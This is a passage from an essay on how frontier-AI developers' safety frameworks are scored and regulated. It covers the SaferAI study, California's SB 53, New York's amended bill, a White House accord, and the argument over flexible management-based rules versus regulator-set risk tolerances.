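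The study has limitations that its authors mostly acknowledge. They scored only written policies, and a company may be more careful in private than its policy suggests, or may break its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI also judged the policies against a standard that its own staff had helped write, and it had helped G42, which came third, with its policy. These ties cast less doubt on the main finding about public input, because anyone can check whether a policy mentions it. Since the criteria mostly concern risk management, a high score wouldn't show that a company had weighed the benefits well.

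### State laws and the White House accord

Two American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to cover these risks, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and decides how much of the risk to accept.

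If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million, but the SaferAI study notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors can test a promise to keep the chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate measures", so the law may encourage vague promises. The maximum fine is also small. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

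Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet such requirements. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls it a weaker alternative to the company's main policy, with no binding provisions on internal use. Companies may have good reasons to separate legal duties from more ambitious goals, but if the law applies only to the compliance framework, the public can't rely on the main policy.

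New York came closer to setting a limit. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court applying that test could have considered a model's benefits and the cost of further safeguards, as in negligence law. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure rules much like California's. The amended law applies from January 2027.

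The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 doesn't appear to set a limit either. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its own limit, but can't judge whether the limit was right unless someone else has set a standard.

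Congress could override the state laws. thezvi describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that would have replaced much state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. A national limit would at least let voters across the country hold one set of officials responsible. But a law that removed the states' powers without giving equivalent ones to a federal regulator would leave the choice to companies.

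### The case for flexible rules

Almost all of these texts are examples of management-based regulation, in which a regulator requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them, and follow the plan. A regulator could instead prescribe a particular safeguard, such as a filter of a certain design, or a result, such as fewer than one successful attack per million attempts.

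Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue for this approach in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) because they think AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for fixed rules. A rule written for chatbots may make no sense for a system that controls a power station, and could be out of date within a year. They also argue that rigid rules would prevent people from finding new uses for AI. A leash lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold of it, and they think regulators should give AI developers similar freedom under continuing human oversight.

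The argument for letting developers choose their own methods is strong for safeguards. Anthropic's filters needed far less computing power after a year of redesign, and a law requiring the 2025 version would have prevented that saving. Developers also know more than regulators about which safeguards will block the fewest legitimate requests.

Some evidence suggests that such rules work elsewhere. Fourteen American states required factories to make plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that the requirement cut reported releases by about 30%, but that the effect faded after roughly six years. The factories reported their releases every year, so researchers could see both the improvement and its end. Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe in this way, so a plan that had stopped working might look the same as one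 that still worked.

Flexibility over how much risk is acceptable is much harder to justify. A company's expertise doesn't entitle it to decide how much danger other people should accept, and a company can change its own limit when it becomes inconvenient. The SaferAI study reports that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because they were badly designed or because its model had exceeded them.

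A regulator could set the risk tolerance after public consultation, taking benefits into account, and leave each company to decide how to stay within it, as the FAA does with aircraft makers. Because AI risk is so hard to estimate, the regulator would probably also have to approve the companies' capability thresholds and update them as the evidence improved. Companies would keep most of the flexibility that Coglianese and Crum want. The EU's AI Office already receives the frameworks of the developers that signed its Code, so it could begin by asking each developer what probability of disaster it has accepted and for what benefits.
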